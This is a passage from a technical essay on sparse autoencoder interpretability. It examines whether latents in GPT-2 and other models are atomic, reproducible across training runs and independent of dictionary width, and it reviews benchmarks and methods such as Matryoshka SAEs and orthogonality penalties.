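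A third possibility for names is conceptual atomism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes as the view that concepts we have single words for have no internal structure. The view draws on Saul Kripke's argument that a name works like a tag, not a description. If we learned that someone else had proved the theorem Gödel is famous for, "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel. Laurence and Margolis suggest a related view, in which a concept has an atomic core linked to descriptions, typical examples and theories.

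On that view, the six meta-latents could be information linked to Einstein, while the core would lie in the part of the direction that the meta-SAE fails to reconstruct. This would explain why the meta-latents identify Einstein so poorly. Four of the six also fit Edison, a prominent figure associated with science and electricity whose name starts with E. The analogy is limited because theories of conceptual structure mostly concern categories such as "bird", not individual people, and they describe minds, not directions in a network.

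### Do the parts combine in the model's behaviour?

Recent experiments test the effect of combining latents, which is more relevant here than another comparison of weights. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a method that adds a latent's direction to a language model's activations and has the model describe its meaning. Adding two directions at half strength each produced merged descriptions. "Love and enthusiasm" and "coffee" became "love of coffee", and "river names" and "overflowing" became "river overflow". These are selected examples, but they show that a model can interpret the sum of two directions as one meaningful combination. They don't show that a latent the SAE learned as a single unit, such as "Einstein", is such a combination.

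Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how well the effects of separate latents add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed different subsets of them, and recorded a behaviour such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then fitted a simple sum to the results:

$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

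Here $g(S)$ is the behaviour when only the latents in $S$ remain, and $\theta_i$ is the effect of keeping latent $i$. The share of variation that the best sum leaves unexplained measures how much the latents interact. As a control, Ma and colleagues divided the same total contribution among 16 random mixtures of the latents' directions.

The sum worked better for latents than for the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it left 2% of the variation unexplained for latents and 12% for the mixtures. Latents are therefore better units than arbitrary directions for predicting these behaviours. They could still be composite, because the effect of an "Einstein" latent might add neatly to the effects of other latents even if it has parts.

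The effects of adding directions to steer a model were less predictable. When Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B, a simple sum left 64% of the variation in its answers to exam questions unexplained. Allowing for interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%. The Tokyo edits also add directions to a model, so the effect of the "-us" meta-latent may depend on which other parts are present.

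The same method could test meta-latents. Researchers could divide the Einstein latent's contribution into its six meta-latents and a remainder, remove different subsets, and compare the results with those from random divisions of the same vector. If "German" is a part that GPT-2 uses, removing it should mainly affect predictions about nationality and language, and removing a random piece of the same size should not have that effect.

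Removing parts one at a time would not be enough. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three latents, with nearly perpendicular directions, that could substitute for one another. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated control tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength made the model produce placeholder text. "Science" and "prominent figures" might also substitute for each other, in which case each would look unimportant when removed alone.

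## Would a second training run at the same width give the same list?

For SAEs like those in the GPT-2 width series, a second run gives mostly the same decoder directions, at least at a width of 3,072. Runs of other types of SAE trained on GPT-2 can agree much less, and even close agreement doesn't show that the latents are the model's own features.

Another width can give a different feature list, and so can another training run at the same width. Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, and the loss has many local optima, which are dictionaries that no small change would improve. Runs with different starting weights can therefore end with different dictionaries. The eight GPT-2 dictionaries mainly test the effect of width, since the series has one dictionary per width and Bloom's log lists the same random seed for all of them.

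### The 94% control

In the control mentioned earlier, Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, and 94% of latents had a match with cosine similarity above 0.7. Shi and colleagues give the width as 3,072. Chance can't explain this agreement, because the closest of 3,072 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.13.

Still, a cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two latents the same. Directions with that cosine are about 45 degrees apart, and one accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length. The test also doesn't measure when the latents fire. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter standard. It calls an SAE identifiable only if independent runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and the same activations, apart from order and sign.

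*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched latents have the same effect. Li trained SAEs on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five random seeds in each of three settings. For each matched pair, Li removed each latent separately and compared the resulting changes in the image model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

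At layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 of the 2,560 pairs had cosines above 0.7 for both their encoder weights and their decoder directions, but 208 of these (41%) failed. In the other two settings, 21% and 11% of such pairs failed. No pair below the cut-off passed in any of the three settings.

The geometry explains many of the failures. At the layer where the SAE operates, the squared difference between two latents' contributions, relative to the squared size of the first, is

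$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activations, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the latents always fire in proportion ($\rho = 1$) and have the best possible ratio ($r = c$), the expression equals $1 - c^2$. At a cosine of 0.7 it is 0.51, about twice Li's limit of 0.25. A pair of latents needs a cosine of at least 0.87 to pass the same test at this layer. It is unclear from the 94% figure how many of the GPT-2 matches are that close.

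### Why do other studies find less agreement?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active on each token. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same text in the same order, and only the starting weights differed.

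Paulo and Belrose paired each latent with a unique latent in the other SAE, choosing the pairs that maximised average cosine similarity. They did this once with encoder weights and once with decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. An earlier post from the same group, EleutherAI, gave 53% for the same model, layer, width and amount of text. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Adding more runs increased the share of latents with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

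Some of the unshared latents are easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 for predicting when it would fire, compared with an average of 0.72. The latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer, often non-English, words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE could have missed the citation latent.

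The type of SAE accounts for some of the gap between 94% and 42%. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared several types on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, using the same matching rule as Leask and colleagues. In the table, a latent is stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it has one in at most 5%.

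| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

At similar sparsity, the L1 SAE is more stable but reconstructs less well. Poorer reconstruction can't be the whole reason for its stability, because the SAEs in the two middle rows explain nearly the same amount of variance and the L1 SAE is still clearly more stable. The GPT-2 width series also uses ReLU with an L1 penalty, which helps explain its high agreement.

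An L1 penalty doesn't guarantee agreement, though. Li's SAEs also used one, but only a fifth of the pairs at layer 6 of DINOv2 were close matches. Those SAEs had about 550 active latents per token and were trained on only 4,000 images.

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap also falls as TopK SAEs get wider, and Li's results suggest the same for SAEs with an L1 penalty. At layer 11 of DINOv2, 79% of pairs were close matches at a width of 3,072, but only 51% were at 6,144. The 94% from the control is therefore not a reliable estimate for GPT2-98304, which is 32 times as wide as the control's dictionaries.

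The stricter matching rule probably lowers Paulo and Belrose's figure too, but it is unclear by how much. Both they and Gerasimov and colleagues found that requiring unique partners makes little difference. Requiring the encoder weights to match could matter more, because those weights also depend on interference from the rest of the dictionary. Longer training should have raised Paulo and Belrose's figure, because they found that it increases overlap and they used 8 billion tokens, compared with 300 million for the GPT-2 series.

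*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that often fewer than half of an SAE's latents recur across seeds. This fairly summarizes the results for wide TopK SAEs, but not for SAEs like the GPT-2 series.

### Measuring consistency

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should routinely report how well independent runs agree. They propose an average instead of a cut-off. For two dictionaries with $n$ latents each, they choose the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that gives the highest value of

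$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}|}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert d'_{\pi(i)} \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the dictionaries contain the same directions, apart from order and sign. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. Song and colleagues present this as a more hopeful result than Paulo and Belrose's, but their score averages the cosines of paired latents, while Paulo and Belrose count shared latents. A pair with a cosine of 0.6 contributes 0.6 to the average but isn't counted as shared.

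Rare latents are less similar across runs. Average similarity was 0.51 for latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those that fired more than about 27,000 times. Wider dictionaries contain more rare latents, which may be one reason their runs are less similar.

Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard SAEs with an L1 penalty, the opposite of the GPT-2 results. Their standard SAEs had more latents that almost never fired, which lowered their average consistency. Song and colleagues also tuned each type for the highest consistency across three runs, so they compared the types at their most consistent settings rather than at equal sparsity. Neither type seems to be more consistent in every case.

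The amount of training data affects which latents an SAE learns, even after reconstruction has stopped improving much. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a version trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's standard rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 47%. The SAEs trained on less data already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token version. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well and still contain mostly different latents.

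### Do unstable latents share a stable space?

When a latent from the first run doesn't reappear in the second, the second run may have missed its content or divided the same content differently. In the earlier map example, two runs might learn different pairs of directions that span the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues think this explains much of the instability they found. They built an artificial dataset in 32 dimensions with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds almost always recovered the other 80. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the runs found roughly the same plane.

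In a set of 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, the main directions of the space spanned by one run's unstable latents accounted for most of the corresponding space in another run. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from the decoder directions of one run worked almost as well on another. So the instability is concentrated in particular regions of GPT-2's activation space.

These regions are much larger than the plane in the artificial data. The unstable latents had an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions really uses) of about 60% of the 768 available, or more than 450 dimensions. Any two spaces of that size overlap heavily, so their similarity is weaker evidence of a shared structure than it is in the artificial data. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

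Losing an unstable latent usually matters less than losing a stable one. Unstable latents fire less often, and many respond to fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Removing unstable latents did less damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to allow for their lower activity. More training doesn't eliminate them, since about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

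### Does agreement show that latents are real?

Agreement between runs is informative only if they started independently. Archetypal SAEs, which build their directions from combinations of data points, had seemed unusually stable. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that the compared runs began with identical dictionaries, so they agreed perfectly before training started. With independent starting points, the method had no advantage.

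The results from Ghosh and colleagues may have a milder version of this problem. In two of their three example matched pairs, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, which suggests that the runs shared their starting weights. Fully independent runs might agree less.

When runs start independently, a latent that appears in both is unlikely to be an accident of initialisation. Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether SAE training would produce agreement on any model. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. The agreement on the trained GPT-2 must therefore depend on something the model learned.

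But the objective can distort real structure in the same way in every run. In the earlier labrador example, the L1 penalty could lead every run to learn one latent for other dogs and another that combines "dog" with "labrador". Two runs would then get the maximum score of 1 on Song and colleagues' measure. Either dictionary would score only 0.85 against the true features, because the combined latent has a cosine of 0.71 with "labrador".

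Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same directions if they share an objective, have enough data, and are trained close to an optimum that is unique apart from the order of the latents. None of these conditions requires the optimal latents to match features that the model uses.

Changing the training objective can also increase agreement between runs while making reconstruction less accurate. Gerasimov and colleagues reduced instability in TopK SAEs by giving more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little, but the variance explained fell substantially.

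Shi and colleagues describe a related case from Braun and colleagues (2024). At one site in a model, the direction with the highest variance had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. Braun and colleagues also found that ordinary SAEs were stable across seeds, while those trained only on the output were not. So reproducible latents aren't necessarily the ones that most affect the model's output.

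Disagreement between runs is also weak evidence against a latent. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on one of their artificial datasets, which had 80 true features. The latents matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs scored only 0.77 against each other. When an SAE has spare latents, several can represent the same feature about equally well, and different runs end up with different ones.

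The 94% control is therefore good evidence that the directions in GPT-2 dictionaries of width 3,072 are mostly reproducible, but only modest evidence that they are real units. Agreement between SAEs trained with different objectives would be stronger evidence that they are. For example, Matryoshka training discourages absorption, so a latent for "dogs except labradors" should be less likely to appear in a Matryoshka SAE than in one with an L1 penalty. A latent that both types of SAE learn is less likely to be a product of one objective, though the two types could still share other biases. Showing that GPT-2 uses the latent would also require changing it and measuring the effect on the model's predictions.

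## If no width is canonical, which dictionary should one use?

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several widths on the task at hand and use whichever works best. This is easy for GPT-2 small because all eight dictionaries are public, but for a model without such a series, training the dictionaries takes a lot of compute. They acknowledge that their methods can't predict which width will suit a task. Newer training methods are designed to make one wide dictionary useful for more purposes. The best-tested of them greatly reduces absorption, but the published tests don't show that any of these methods gives the same list of latents at every width.

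### Which GPT-2 dictionary works best?

Leask and colleagues ran two kinds of test on the width series. The first, sparse probing, measures how well a few latents can detect a known concept. They picked the latents most relevant to each concept, trained a simple classifier on those latents' activations, and tested it on new text. They used eight datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews or identifying the language of a text, and ran each test with one latent and again with 50.

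These two versions can favour different widths. Suppose a narrow dictionary has one latent for French, while a wider one has seven latents that each fire on a different seventh of French texts. If half of the test texts are French, the narrow dictionary's latent scores 100%. The best of the seven scores only 57%, although all seven together would score 100%. A single-latent probe therefore penalises splitting, while a 50-latent probe mostly tests whether the dictionary holds the information.

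In the GPT-2 tests, the best width depended on the dataset. Leask and colleagues call the relationship between width and accuracy complex, and no simple rule such as "wider is better" fits it.

The second test was targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which measures whether removing the latents for one concept leaves other concepts intact. It starts with texts in several classes, such as biographies sorted by profession, and a separate probe (a simple classifier) for each class, trained on the model's activations. For each class, every latent gets a relevance score:

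$$I = (\bar f_{\text{in}} - \bar f_{\text{out}})\,(d \cdot P)$$

Here $\bar f_{\text{in}}$ and $\bar f_{\text{out}}$ are the latent's average activations on texts inside and outside the class, $d$ is its decoder direction, and $P$ is the probe's direction. A latent scores highly if it fires mainly on the class and pushes the model's activation towards $P$. The researcher sets the highest-scoring latents to zero and remeasures every probe's accuracy.

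Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ before any removal, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after removing the latents for class $i$. The score is the average damage to the intended probe minus the average damage to the others:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

If removing a class's latents lowers the accuracy of its own probe by 30 percentage points and of each other probe by 2 points, the score is 0.28. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) print the formula with the opposite sign in *SAEBench* but treat higher scores as better. Leask and colleagues leave out $A_j$, which doesn't change the score because each $A_j$ has the same weight in both averages and cancels.

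Splitting and combining can both lower this score. When a concept is split over many latents, removing a fixed number leaves some of it behind. When a latent combines several concepts, removing it also damages other probes. With up to 50 latents removed, scores on the two datasets that Leask and colleagues used tended to fall as the GPT-2 dictionaries widened, but not at every step.

This trend is weaker evidence than it appears because TPP scores vary with the random seed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the same tests five times on one Gemma 2 2B SAE, changing only the seed. With 50 latents removed, TPP averaged 0.094 and had a standard deviation of 0.021. If GPT-2 scores are equally noisy, the highest and lowest scores among eight equally good dictionaries would typically differ by about 0.06, so noise could easily explain the uneven steps.

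A general decline over eight widths is harder to attribute to chance, but its meaning is unclear. Chanin found that TPP with 50 or more latents removed fell as SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse if TPP measured their quality. On artificial data with known features, TPP with 10 latents removed had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely the latents' directions matched the true ones. Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, advises against using TPP to evaluate SAEs.

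Sparse probing did better in the same audit. Single-latent scores averaged 0.722, with a standard deviation of 0.009, and on the artificial data they correlated at 0.70 with how well the SAE had recovered the true directions. These scores are averages over five datasets, so results for a single dataset are probably noisier, and some of the differences between datasets in the GPT-2 tests may be due to chance.

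### What does a wider dictionary trade away?

Karvonen and colleagues tested seven types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, at three widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The main results for width come from Gemma:

| Measure | Most types of SAE, as width grows | Matryoshka SAEs, as width grows |
|---|---|---|
| How well the model predicts text from the reconstruction | Improves | Improves |
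| How well a written description predicts when a latent fires | Improves | Improves |
| Absorption | Gets worse | Gets slightly worse |
| Spurious correlation removal | Usually gets worse | Usually improves |

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether a dictionary has separate latents for two concepts that usually appear together. In one version, a classifier learns to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. The researcher removes the latents most relevant to gender and tests the classifier on a balanced set. The score is the share of the accuracy lost to gender bias that removing the latents recovers. If the biased classifier gets 60%, an unbiased one gets 95%, and removing the latents raises accuracy to 74%, the score is 0.4.

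Removing a fixed number of latents removes a smaller share of a wider dictionary, which could by itself lower SCR. Karvonen and colleagues report that SCR still declines with width when they vary the number removed, and they suggest splitting or absorption as the cause. Their account is inconsistent for ReLU SAEs, the type in the GPT-2 series, because a figure caption lists ReLU SAEs among the types that improve with width.

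They also tested the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents. Reconstruction and descriptions again improved with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. They trained all their own SAEs on the same 500 million tokens, so latents in the wider ones had fewer examples on average, as in the GPT-2 series.

SCR has problems similar to those of TPP. When 10 latents were removed on Chanin's artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When 50 or more were removed, better SAEs tended to score lower. The main evidence that width has a drawback is therefore absorption, which Chanin did not audit because it measures one specific fault rather than overall quality.

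Sparsity matters as well as width. Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often made latents easier to interpret, while a higher L0 improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. They suggest an L0 of 50–150 as a compromise for most purposes. The GPT-2 dictionaries fall below this range, with L0s of 35 to 44, although the best range may differ for a smaller model. Comparing only the eight public dictionaries could therefore miss a better combination of width and sparsity.

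### How far does the advice help?

GPT2-98304 has the lowest reconstruction error of the eight dictionaries, so it is the natural choice when accurate reconstruction matters most. It is also better than GPT2-768 for studying individual days of the week, because the smaller dictionary doesn't separate them. For a general concept such as "weekday", a narrower dictionary may have one latent that covers every case, where a wider one has several that miss some cases.

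For other tasks, if researchers choose the dictionary with the highest score, that score will tend to overstate how good the dictionary is. If all eight dictionaries were equally good at single-latent probing and had the noise that Chanin measured, the highest score would be about 0.013 above their shared true score on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the width on one set of examples and reporting its performance on another.

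They should also compare the result with methods that don't use a dictionary. Chanin cites one study in which ordinary logistic regression on a model's activations detected concepts better than SAE-based probes. In another, prompting and the difference between average activations steered models better than SAE latents. If you already know the concept and have labelled examples, you may not need an SAE.

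An SAE is more useful when you don't know in advance what to look for, but then you have no task score for choosing its width. It is reasonable to analyze the same text with both a narrow and a wide dictionary, since a pattern that appears in only one of them may come from that dictionary's width.

### Can one dictionary keep both general and specific latents?

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs so that researchers would not have to choose between general and specific latents. A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries. The smallest uses only the first latents in the list, the next adds more, and the largest uses them all. Each has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and training minimises the sum of their errors:

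$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The set $\mathcal{M}$ holds the nested widths, and the last term revives dead latents. For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used widths of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while the last 34,816 contribute only to the one that uses the full width.

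The labrador example shows why this discourages absorption. In an ordinary SAE, the "dog" latent can stay off for labradors because the "labrador" latent supplies the dog content. Suppose a smaller nested dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador". If the "dog" latent fires at $1-\delta$ on labradors instead of 1, it adds $\delta^2$ to the smaller reconstruction's squared error and saves $\lambda\delta$ in the L1 penalty, counting the penalty once. The loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$, or 0.05 when $\lambda$ is 0.1, compared with $\delta = 1$ without the nested dictionary. The Gemma SAEs use BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty, but the smaller reconstructions discourage absorption in the same way.

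Bussmann and colleagues saw this difference in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent and the general one no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for Lily and Sue, as well as a general one that still fired on both names.

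On Gemma 2 2B, they compared Matryoshka and ordinary BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, for first letters of words | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents needed to detect a first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by about 90% with only slightly worse reconstruction, but training takes about 50% longer with five nested dictionaries. They also did much better on SCR and TPP, though Chanin's audit makes those gains hard to interpret.

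The benefit may be smaller for GPT-2 small. Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka advantage on SCR disappeared in Pythia-160M, a model close in size to GPT-2 small, and that absorption followed a different pattern there. They suggest that small models represent concepts such as spelling and professions less robustly. Bussmann and colleagues also tested models trained only on board games, whose true features are known, and found that Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other types at low L0 and somewhat worse at high L0.

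### Does the hierarchy come from the model or the method?

A sceptic could object that a Matryoshka SAE finds a hierarchy because its loss imposes one. Song and colleagues explain that the objective is designed to put general features in the inner dictionaries and specialised ones in the outer ones, so finding that order after training isn't evidence that the language model organises its features the same way. The inner latents are also those that reduce error most when the dictionary is small, so they could include features that are specific but very common.

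The objection doesn't undermine the absorption results, because Bussmann and colleagues found the first-letter directions by training probes on Gemma's activations, without using the SAE. The Matryoshka latents matched these directions better than the ordinary SAE's latents did. In their artificial data, which had a known hierarchy, the Matryoshka SAE recovered both parents and children, while the ordinary SAE's parent latents didn't activate when a child was present. These are good reasons to prefer the nested loss when the features are hierarchical, but they don't show that all of a model's features are.

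Nesting also requires choosing how many widths to use, and that choice affects the results. With three nested dictionaries instead of five, Bussmann and colleagues got better predictions from the reconstruction but more absorption. With ten, they got slightly less absorption but much worse predictions and descriptions. Drawing the widths at random during training worked almost as well as fixing them, so the exact boundaries may not matter much.

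Current benchmarks are a poor guide to choosing a dictionary. Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs with one to four levels, using three random seeds for each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants beyond chance, and four of those were basic reconstruction measures. On several others, the best variant differed with each seed.

Matryoshka training makes the choice of total width less risky, since general latents are more likely to survive in a large dictionary. But Bussmann and colleagues compared scores across widths, not latents, and two dictionaries with the same absorption rate can contain different latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity. The smallest nested dictionaries may also be prone to hedging, as ordinary narrow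 ones are.

### Penalising latents that are easy to rebuild

Levinson trained an SAE on GPT-2 large with a penalty on latents that a jointly trained meta-SAE could easily rebuild. The penalty lowered the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5% compared with one ordinary SAE, but that figure may overstate the effect. The ordinary SAE had an average correlation of 0.00227, while four others that Levinson trained averaged about 0.00215 and hardly differed from one another. Measured against those four, the reduction is only about 2%. Levinson cites their close agreement as evidence that the effect isn't random variation, but it also makes the original baseline look unusually high.

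The effect on GPT-2's predictions was small. The ordinary SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 2.5%, and the new SAE's raised it by 3.1%. In Gemma 2 9B, the same penalty settings raised explanation scores by 8.6%, but the changes in correlation were small and inconsistent, and Levinson had not trained those SAEs to convergence.

In one of Levinson's examples, an ordinary SAE had one latent for "let", while the new SAE had separate ones for suggestions ("Let's go"), transitions ("Let me now turn to") and permission. This looks much like ordinary feature splitting. When the "talk" latent split in the GPT-2 series, most of the narrower latents needed more meta-latents than the original, which suggests they were less atomic. The three narrower "let" latents may therefore not be more atomic than the one broad latent.

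The explanation scores for the "let" latents are inconclusive. The original scored 0.641, and the three new ones scored 0.646, 0.273 and 0.497. In a more convincing example from Gemma, the new SAE split a "cookies" latent that had covered both food and web browsers. The two meanings share little besides the word, so it is hard to defend a latent for both as a single concept.

None of these examples shows the penalty splitting a combination like "Einstein" into its parts. In principle, it could do so by pushing the Einstein direction away from the directions it shares with science and Germany, leaving other latents to represent that content. But more latents would then have to fire on each mention of Einstein, and because BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents, fewer could fire elsewhere.

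Levinson used one SAE width for each model, so the experiments don't test whether the list is independent of width. The method also requires a width for the meta-SAE, which Levinson set at about 9% of the main SAE's width without testing alternatives.

### Keeping latents at right angles

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise latents whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity, to reduce both absorption and the merging of independent features. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a similar penalty, the sum of the squared dot products between decoder directions.

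In the colour and shape example, the six latents for three colours and three shapes can all be at right angles, so they incur no penalty for similarity. With nine latents for the combinations, "blue square" has a cosine of 0.5 with every other latent that shares its colour or shape, such as "blue circle". There are 18 such pairs, and their squared cosines add up to 4.5. A strong enough penalty would therefore make the six simpler latents the better choice, even though they require two active latents per object.

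But latents at right angles aren't necessarily atomic. In the toy model from Anders and colleagues, the SAEs learned diagonal directions that mixed two features. Those diagonals are at right angles to each other, just like the original axes, so the penalty doesn't favor either set. The penalty can also push apart directions that are similar in the model, as "Monday" and "Tuesday" might be. Levinson's penalty is more selective because it targets latents that can be rebuilt from a few shared parts, rather than every similar pair.

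An orthogonality penalty can also depend on width. If it sums over all pairs of latents, as in *Superposition Without Interference?*, doubling the dictionary roughly quadruples the number of pairs. For random directions, the total penalty would be more than 16,000 times as large at 98,304 latents as at 768. Averaging over pairs would remove this growth, but at most 768 directions can be at right angles to each other in GPT-2 small's residual stream, so wider dictionaries must have some overlap. According to Levinson, OrtSAE compares latents within separate chunks of the dictionary, which keeps the computation manageable. Neither penalty guarantees that a wider dictionary will keep the latents of a narrower one.

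### Choosing active latents one at a time

Another approach is to improve the encoder. In 2025, Costa and colleagues proposed an SAE that encodes with matching pursuit, which finds the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. Once a latent has accounted for some content, a second latent for the same content has little left to match. This could help with dictionaries assembled from several widths, such as the Frankenstein hybrids, where overlapping latents fired together and overshot the activation.

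Matching pursuit doesn't remove the incentive to combine features, however. The earlier activation on "Monday" had 3 units along a general weekday direction and 4 along a Monday direction at right angles to it. If the dictionary has a latent for each direction, matching pursuit selects "Monday" first and "weekday" second. If it instead has a compound latent pointing along the whole activation, matching pursuit selects that one with a strength of 5, and nothing remains for "weekday". Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second uses one latent instead of two, so training that limits the number of active latents would still favour the compound.

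Better encoding can also help explain why SAEs disagree. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* applies a version of matching pursuit to dictionaries from separate training runs and checks whether their activations then match. If they do, the original encoders caused much of the disagreement; otherwise, the dictionaries themselves differ in ways that matter. The same test on GPT2-768 and GPT2-1536 would help show how much of the effect of width comes from the one-step encoder. Chanin's artificial-data tests included matching pursuit SAEs, but all at one width.

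### Do some latents survive at every width?

A more modest goal is to find individual latents that don't depend on width, even if the full dictionary does. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* hypothesizes that a set of atomic features exists and predicts that SAEs of increasing size should recover a growing set of stable features. It reports that this happens in SAEs trained on two large embedding models. The GPT-2 series contains at least some such latents. For example, the latent for "with" has almost the same direction in GPT2-768 and GPT2-1536.

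Of the results discussed here, this one bears most directly on whether latents are independent of width, but stability doesn't prove that a latent is atomic. In the colour and shape example, splitting can stop at nine combined latents, which would then reappear at every greater width even though each has two simpler parts. Stable latents are still a sensible place to start an analysis, because conclusions about them depend less on which dictionary the researcher chose.
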